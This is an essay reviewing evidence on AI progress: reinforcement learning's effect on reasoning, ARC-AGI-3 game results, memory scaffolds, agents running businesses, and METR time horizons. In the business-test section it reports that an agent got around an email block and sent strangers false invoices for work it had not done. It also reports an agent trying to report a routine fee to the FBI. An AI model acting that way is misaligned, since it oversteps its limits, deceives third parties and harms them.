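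Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Where the base models often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from finishing more answers within the limit. On the physics problems where the trained models did better with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and their base models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80% on the same problems. Finishing more answers accounted for all of ProRL v2's gain on physics under its training limit of about 8,000 tokens, at least by the main measure. Models trained for longer did not have noticeably greater reach.

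Yang also examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The base model solved 87 of them with 56 more attempts. In another 22 cases, the difference disappeared when Yang generated the answers again, and in nine the answers differed only in form. That left three problems where the trained model had done physics that the base model had not.

Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, which should inflate reach, yet reach was still small. However, the definition excludes any problem on which the base model ran out of tokens even once. Counting those that the base model never solved raises ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. All but one of the comparisons also started from models that had already learned to reason at length, partly by imitating stronger reasoning models, so they are little help in judging how much reinforcement learning contributed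 to those stronger models.

The strongest recent evidence on the other side comes from agents. *KARL* (2026) describes training GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to answer questions by searching through documents over many steps. After three rounds of training, the model's best result from two attempts at one set of questions was better, on average, than the base model's best from 16. The developers left the training questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts out of the reinforcement learning. The trained model still solved 37% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

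This looks more like a new ability than the maths results do, but the comparison stops at 16 attempts, and Yue's crossovers often took more attempts than that. Some of the "unsolved" questions may also have been solvable all along, since a model with a 3% chance of success on each attempt will fail 16 times in a row about 61% of the time.

KARL's training also improved the model's ability to summarize its own notes, which matters for long tasks. When a search produces more text than the model can take in, it has to compress its notes and continue from the summary. When the researchers had the trained model write only the summaries and left the searching to the untrained model, the score on a difficult search test rose from 0.44 to 0.54. Nobody had demonstrated how to write those summaries, so the model must have learned what to keep based on whether its answers turned out to be right.

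An experiment on a very small model suggests how both sides could be right. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a model with 100 million weights on invented arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct.

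On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had already covered, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as in Yue's result. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen, and the gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not bring the same benefit.

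They also varied how familiar the wording was, for example by moving the same arithmetic from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data used the new setting, reinforcement learning failed to produce the skill there. With 1%, all of it problems with two operations, reinforcement learning could extend the model's weak ability to problems with 20. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers made it harder for the model to earn rewards with faulty reasoning.

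These results support a narrower version of the novelty claim. Reinforcement learning can teach a model tasks that its pretraining didn't cover, but only if the model sometimes succeeds at them with the skills it already has. How far this can extend a model's abilities depends on how many useful tasks it can work up to through a suitable series of easier ones.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

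Most work has no known answer or test suite, so it matters whether training on checkable tasks also improves performance elsewhere. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied this by varying the training tasks and the source of the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on 5,000 prompts at a time. Some versions got their rewards from a checker that compared the final answer with a known one, and others from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human preferences to score whole answers.

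The researchers then tested each version on maths and on two benchmarks of open-ended conversation, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another language model judges which of two answers is better. The score is the share of comparisons won.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths | Checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
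| Maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on checkable maths improved conversation, but the gain on AlpacaEval was only about half that from training on conversation. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, still did not close the gap, scoring 30.3% on AlpacaEval. Conversation training improved maths almost as much as maths training did.

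The study measures how highly a judge rates a single answer. It can't show whether advice on replacing a supplier would have worked, and none of the tasks required a series of decisions. A reward model and a judge may also favor the same features of an answer even when those features have little to do with results. The experiment therefore shows that training on tasks with checkable answers transfers partly to tasks without a known answer, but not whether it transfers to tasks whose results take months to appear.

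Studies of agents test transfer between long tasks more directly, though these tasks still have a checker. *KARL* reports that training on one type of biomedical search question raised the score on a differently structured test, QAMPARI, from 45.9 to 50.8. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six outside tests, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points, after reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks. On SWE-Marathon, where building a program takes several hours, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one, using a scaffold it had never used in training. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and all six tests involve programming, but the result shows skills carrying over to much longer work of a similar kind.

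Transfer between different kinds of task is less dependable. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained in a single environment, such as a simulated shop or household, usually improved in others too, but by less, and sometimes got worse. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents trained in one environment often got worse in others. So practice in one environment doesn't reliably teach an agent how to act in general, but practice in a great many might, because habits that work in only one would earn few rewards overall.

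### One environment at a time, or a general skill?

One forecast is that reinforcement learning will keep widening what models can do, roughly one kind of environment at a time. Progress would then depend on how quickly developers can build tasks with good checkers, and models would remain weaker in areas without such tasks. The rival forecast is that enough varied environments will teach models a general skill at pursuing goals, which would also work in situations not covered in training.

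Two posts by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, fit the first forecast, though neither says that skills can't transfer. *trust me bro just one more rl scale* (2025) responds to the argument that AI companies had been spending computing power on poor environments, and that good ones would bring a sudden jump in ability. It argues that better environments had probably already driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvement would mostly continue the existing trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) adds that large increases in reinforcement learning had made progress somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes more of the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 to reinforcement learning, but expects a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a large share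 of computing power.

The argument that Redwood rejects, that better environments will produce a broad jump, is close to the second forecast. *KARL* makes a narrower claim of the same kind, that training on one search task teaches general search behaviour, and cites the gains on other search tests. Despite their results on maths, Yue and colleagues also suggested that larger-scale training and interaction with an environment over many turns might produce reasoning that the base model lacks.

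The lack of a sudden jump in 2025 is evidence against an abrupt version of the second forecast, but a general skill could also develop gradually. A better test would be to train models on increasing numbers of environments and measure each model's performance on kinds of task left out of its training. The results would favour the second forecast if performance on those tasks kept rising with the number of environments, and the first if it levelled off while performance on the trained kinds kept improving.

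The difference matters most for work that can't become a training environment. A firm can't go through the same year 16 times to see which decisions work out better than average, and a simulated year would again rest on guesses about the competitor. A model would have to learn the necessary skill somewhere else and apply it at the firm, or learn from events as the year went on.

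## Can current systems learn an unfamiliar situation while they are in it?

Suppose sales at the small firm fall by a third in June. The owner has to notice that this is more than the usual summer dip and find out why, perhaps by calling customers who have stopped ordering. If the owner learns that a competitor has halved its prices, they have to revise their understanding of the market, because the old one would lead them to stock the wrong amount and charge the wrong prices. In September, when the best salesperson leaves, the owner still has to keep the new understanding in mind.

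An AI system can fail at any of these steps: it can explain away the fall, act before checking, draw the wrong conclusion, or reach the right one but not retain it. The last failure is a particular risk for language models because their weights normally stay fixed once they are in use.

### Where a system can keep what it learns

A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results from its tools. Anything in the window can affect the next token immediately, and when this improves the model's performance, researchers call it in-context learning. The main limit is the window's size. If an office agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens a day, a window of a million tokens holds 20 working days, while a working year of 250 days produces 12.5 million tokens.

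External notes are files or databases that the scaffold keeps for later. They have almost unlimited room, but the model has to select what to write down before it is clear what will matter, then look it up at the right moment. Many scaffolds also use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation when the context window fills up and continues from the summary.

The third place is the weights. A model doesn't have to look up what its weights contain, and changing them can affect how it handles everything else. But training usually needs many examples, and it can damage skills the model already had. Some competitors have used test-time training, which means training the model during the test. In 2024, this method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a visual puzzle set that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, and the program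 briefly trains the model on examples like these before it answers.

*The Horizon Gap* separates three properties that people often confuse. Horizon is a property of the task, and context length is a property of the model. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system and depends on whether the system still has a piece of information later. Any of the three can be present without the others. Converting an archive of invoices takes thousands of steps but hardly any memory, since each invoice can be handled separately. A model with an enormous context window has no long-term memory if nothing carries over between sessions.

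According to the survey, it is an open problem how much of an agent's success on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. Some of the best evidence comes from a set of simple computer games.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the games in March 2026 and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. For example, pressing a key might move a blue block and shorten a bar at the edge of the screen. The player would have to work out that they control the block, that the bar shows how many moves are left, and that the level ends when the block reaches a particular shape.

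Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics. They also tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also had programs play at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that luck alone couldn't get anyone past the first level.

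The score depends on how far a player gets and how many actions they take. A system that tries everything scores badly even if it eventually wins, but systems have unlimited time to think between actions. The foundation set the human standard by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. People can solve all the games, but not everyone solves them efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

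The first AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

Part of the problem was memory. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, it found that the foundation's scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most the last 42 pictures.

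OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted the change because the settings were available to everyone and OpenAI had not developed them for this test. He asked only that developers report their settings and costs.

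The next generation of models nearly reached the maximum score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that model's scores with two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, while the other uses the developer's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long histories. The figures for later models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Results*.

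| Model | Release | Standard scaffold | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The effect of memory was even larger when GPT-6 Astra did less reasoning. At its "low" setting, the score rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. With reasoning switched off, it rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the benefit can't come only from preserving private reasoning, and a fuller record of the game presumably helped too. These are among the largest gains measured from changing what a model can remember. However, the standard scaffold is unusually restrictive, and a more ordinary one would leave less room for improvement.

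Memory explains only part of the improvement, because the models also got better. With the standard scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

GPT-6 Astra's records partly show how it learned. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, noting where objects were, what each control did and which changes to make in what order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes. It added a second for combat when it met the guards, then a third that modelled moving patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen, which is a direct way to notice that an earlier understanding of the game is wrong.

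Outside developers have built the same check into their scaffolds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes an agent called Retrodict, which must show that a proposed rule fits everything recorded so far before taking more actions. Another agent, Tycho, tries to disprove its model of the game before using it to plan, and scored 100% on the public games in July 2026. Such external checks may matter a lot because, according to *The Horizon Gap*, models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it without something external to compare it to.

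With the developer's memory features and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of the games' levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems, even after the systems could finish the games.

These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the novelty claim. The models had not seen the private games, yet they learned the rules from a small number of actions. In Chollet's terms, though, the situations were new to the system but not entirely new to its developers, who knew the general format if not the particular games. The foundation suspects that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning although the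 prompt did not mention it. The public ARC-AGI-3 games had been available for months before GPT-6 came out, and practice on similar ones could have taught the model a good routine for exploring.

The games are also much simpler than a business. Most take a person a few minutes, and none should take much more than 20. The same action in the same state always has the same result, every level has a definite end, and the designers' rules don't change. The owner of the small firm would have to keep relearning the situation as the competitor changed it.

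### From Pallet Town to the credits

Pokémon, by contrast, is long but extremely well documented. In the early games, a player explores a large map, trains creatures and beats eight gym leaders before a final set of battles. This takes thousands of actions, but walkthroughs on the web describe almost every room.

Language models were bad at Pokémon at first. In early experiments that Anthropic published in February 2025, Claude 3 Sonnet failed to leave the house where the game begins, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders. In a public stream of a later run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent days wandering around one cave. It often misread the screen, and its notes could preserve a mistaken idea about where the exit was.

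In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue with a lot of help from its scaffold, the software an independent developer built to connect it to the game. The scaffold read information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text, including a map of where it had been. The model could also pass difficult routes and puzzles to specialised helpers. Much of the ability to see and remember the game world therefore came from the developer's software.

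By 2026 the models needed much less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of one of the original games, with a scaffold that supplied only the screen image. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* notes that Anthropic reported the same for Claude Fable 5. This "vision-only" setup limited what the models could see, but they may still have used notes or summaries.

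GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon but scored 7.8% on unfamiliar games that take most people a few minutes. With better memory it reached 38.3% on the public ones, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. A long familiar game was easier for it than a short unfamiliar one, which supports the novelty claim over the length claim for models of that date. GPT-6 Astra removed most of that difference two months later.

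Some other games fall between these extremes. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. That data couldn't have included a guide to the game, but it probably included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

### Sotala's simple failures

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025), by Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI, lists mistakes made by models that an elementary school pupil might avoid. Sotala concluded that the models could handle tasks close to their training, but that this training did not generalise well enough to handle truly unfamiliar situations.

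One task was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved one piece into an occupied square, lost track of another and claimed that it had checked the answer. GPT-4.5 called a 30-move solution the shortest, although a solver found one with 15. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, which it had not used without that prompt, and then wrote a program that found the 15-move solution.

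The best models of 2026 no longer seem to have this weakness. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far larger planning puzzles without tools, and GPT-6 Astra accurately tracked moving objects in games it had never seen.

Someone Sotala quotes repeatedly beat OpenAI's o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trick in one conversation. Although all the lost games were in its context window, the model made random changes instead of finding its mistake. ARC-AGI-3 requires learning from recent failures in much harder games, so the best current models have largely overcome this problem too, at least where the result of each move is visible at once. Models also used to break simple instructions, such as to ask only one question at a time, but GPT-4.5 already appeared to follow that one in Sotala's brief trial.

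The fiction-writing mistakes are harder to judge. Claude gave a teenager "centuries" of experience because most people in the story's world were very old. It had a character touch an object in her jacket pocket after she had left the jacket in a closet. It also suggested that two federal agents pose as safety inspectors to enter a hospital they already had the authority to search. Sotala attributes these mistakes to a familiar pattern overriding the details of the particular case. Businesses are full of such patterns, but ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether they still cause these mistakes, because its designers removed the language and cultural knowledge that the patterns come from.

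Sotala wrote that later success on these tasks would not be evidence of progress, since AI companies could train models on them. That is reasonable for the exact tasks on the list, but not for new tasks of the same kind. If models keep passing simple tests that nobody could have trained them on, the underlying weakness is probably shrinking.

### Running a shop

Businesses come closer to the firm's difficult year, because orders, prices and promises still matter weeks later. In 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, introduced a simulated business called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, pays a small daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices over many simulated months.

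Each of these jobs is simple, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average finished with more money than the one person who tried the task. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, and tried to restock from goods that weren't there. It never worked out what was wrong. It decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude had noticed that events didn't match its beliefs, but it revised the wrong belief and acted on the result.

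Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to have caused them. Later models did better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a simulated year in the second version of the test with an average of about $8,000.

In April 2026, Andon Labs also began a real-world test, putting an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm where people made the coffee. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported that by mid-May the agent had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was on setup, and the agent had arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements competently. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no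 dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days, and on others ordered it too late for the café to sell sandwiches.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of old orders once they dropped out of its context window. That would explain the repeated orders, and an ordinary stock list might fix them. It explains the tomatoes less well. They look more like Sotala's fiction mistakes, because the agent seems to have ordered what cafés usually buy without accounting for what this café served.

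In the latest tests, the agents also had to invent the business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Most had spent the majority of that time paused at their own instruction, and Meta's Muse once paused for more than 40 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many unsolicited emails that its email providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled. Qwen had learned enough from the block to find a way around it, but the false invoices were worse than the unsolicited emails.

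Andon Labs began a stricter version with newer models on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and could not send unsolicited messages or get help from people (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Claude's businesses made 11 sales in total and lost about $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost about $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little.

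The models couldn't find a quick way to make money in either test, but few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours, and neither test had human competitors. The period was also too short to show whether an agent learns. Testing that would require letting an agent run a business for months and checking whether its later decisions were better than its earlier ones.

### Is continual learning the missing piece?

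In the June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A language model may be better than a new employee on the first day but not have improved six months later. Patel had spent about a hundred hours trying to make models useful for jobs such as editing transcripts, and found no good way to give them the feedback one would give a person.

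Patel compared this with teaching the saxophone. A child tries to play, hears how it sounds and adjusts. Imagine instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has never held a saxophone. However good the notes became, nobody would learn to play from them. Patel accepted that models can improve a good deal within a session, but that understanding disappears when the session ends, and a written summary may lose what mattered. (Patel has since shortened the forecasts in the essay, though the argument about feedback doesn't depend on them.)

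In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes argues that imitation can't supply the missing ability. He doubts that a network could copy how AlphaZero improves, because each change a learner makes builds on the changes before it. He thinks the only practical way to find out where a million such changes lead is to make them. A model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the whole process in its context window, which he considers hopeless for any large amount of learning.

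The ARC-AGI-3 results limit this argument but don't refute it. A model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a new game from a modest number of actions, more efficiently than most people. Byrnes's own test, in which a model would have to learn linear algebra without having seen it in training, is much harder because each idea in linear algebra builds on several others. A new game may only require the model to recombine ideas it already has, such as walls, keys and patrols. It is unclear how far in-context learning can go before it needs concepts that the weights don't contain.

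### Notes, scripts and successors

One reply to Patel and Byrnes is that a system may not need to change its weights because it can rely on notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests this idea fairly directly. The agent runs on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to fit on one graphics card. It tries a short series of actions to test an idea about a game, then saves to its files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any reusable scripts. The files remain when the context window is cleared. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Reinforcement learning before the competition also contributed to one of the selected entries, so the notes don't fully explain the result.

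The scripts partly solve the problem in the saxophone example. A written tip may be a poor substitute for practice, but a program that carries out a procedure can work perfectly the first time someone else runs it. GPT-6 Astra's maze and patrol programs were skills that could be passed on this way. The method works for anything the model can turn into code, including a lot of office work, such as checking invoices or reordering stock. It works less well for negotiating with a supplier, which depends largely on judging how a particular person will react.

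Better search may also reduce the need to decide in advance what to keep in a record. The winning entry in the 2026 ARC Prize paper competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gives a model a complete record of what it saw and did, and lets it search that record with code. The office agent with 12.5 million tokens a year could store everything cheaply, but it would have difficulty knowing in September that a conversation from March is worth looking for.

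*The Horizon Gap* distinguishes between carrying information within one context window, through a single task that is too long for the window, and from one task to the next. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 17.5% to 98.0% and the gain that *KARL* reports from better summaries both belong to the first two kinds. Patel's complaint is about the third kind, and success at a game that lasts a few minutes is only indirect evidence about that.

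A second reply is that one model's experience can train the next. Frieder's system already records the exact tokens an agent produces and the probability the model gave them, so that developers can use its runs for reinforcement learning or to train another model. A company could do this for millions of conversations and working sessions across thousands of workplaces, which would give it a kind of experience that no human worker has. ARC Prize's list of results has GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in September, and GPT-6.2 in November, so a firm could get a more experienced model several times in one year.

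This would probably improve general skills more than knowledge of any one workplace. A new model might be better at dealing with bankrupt suppliers, but it wouldn't know that a particular firm's biggest customer always pays late unless it had access to that firm's records. Many firms would refuse to let an AI company train on their records. The developer also has to decide which recorded decisions were good. That is easy when a game ends in a win or a loss, but when a firm cuts its prices in June and survives until December, the record doesn't show whether the price cut helped or hurt.

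## How long a task can AI systems now complete?

METR estimates that by November 2026, the leading AI models had about an even chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's time horizon is based on how long a person would need for the tasks, not how long the model runs. When models succeed at METR's tasks, they are usually several times faster than people.

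### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It asks them to work as fast as they can and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the human time is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours.

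METR then has the model attempt each task, currently six times, within a limit on time and tokens. A program scores every attempt. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's success to human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The number α reflects how capable the model is, and β how much its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The fitting program finds the α and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

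Suppose the program finds that α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, with t in minutes. The 50% horizon is then 2^7, or 128 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. The same curve gives a prediction for every other length:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 24% |
| 16 hours | 15% |

These invented numbers are close to the real ones for GPT-5. When the model came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that METR had given it a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

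The logistic curve is a convenient description, but other curves fit too, and the choice matters more at the ends of the curve than in the middle. If the model in the example had a constant failure rate, as Ord once proposed, it would still succeed half the time at 128 minutes but less than 1% of the time at 16 hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared both kinds of curve on a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems. Both kinds produced much the same ranking of the models and similar horizons.

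METR (2026) has also warned that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because α and β determine the whole curve. If a new model improves only on very long tasks, its fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks. This weakens arguments that rely on the ratio between the two horizons, including some of those about constant failure rates.

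METR counts a task as long only if it cannot easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the archive of invoices is a short task however many files it contains. As an example of a long task, METR gives debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes another problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task is a suitable test of the length claim because its steps depend on one another.

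The people METR times are new to each project. An engineer who normally maintains the code would often be much faster, so a two-hour task in METR's tests may be a short job for them.

### From two seconds to a working week

METR has changed its set of tasks twice since 2025, and the figures depend partly on which set it used. The table shows 50% horizons on the first two sets. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, gives the figure for GPT-2. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published the other figures on the second set in January 2026.

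| Model | Release | First set (1.0) | Second set (1.1) | 95% interval on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
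| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |

GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by more than an hour between the two sets of tasks, although the model was the same. For the second set, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. Many of the revisions and removals dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but that had little effect on the scores.

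The new tasks also raised the estimated speed of progress. On the first set, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the first set and 131 days on the second, because older models had shorter horizons on the second set and newer models had longer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Zhao counts 155 tasks that appear in both sets, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

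By the spring of 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, but thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

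METR published a larger revision on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, some of which test judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

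The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Going from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to a 40-hour week for GPT-6 Astra in September would take 1.7 doublings, or one every four months. This is close to the reported rate, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the two figures are also compatible with a much faster or slower rate.

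The growth surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6 in February, Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. The November figure, a working week, is well above the first forecast but below the second.

### How reliable are the figures?

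The data are weakest for the longest tasks, the range that the leading models have now reached. The second set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26. Across the whole set, 29% of tasks have values from experts instead of measured times, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

Having few long tasks also makes it hard to estimate a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, because METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that length. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. When most of the data come from shorter tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a handful of results and on how METR fits the curve. In March 2026, for example, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which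 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

Six attempts at one task provide a lot of information about that task but much less about other tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if attempts were independent and the standard curve were right, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks. The real share was 83%.

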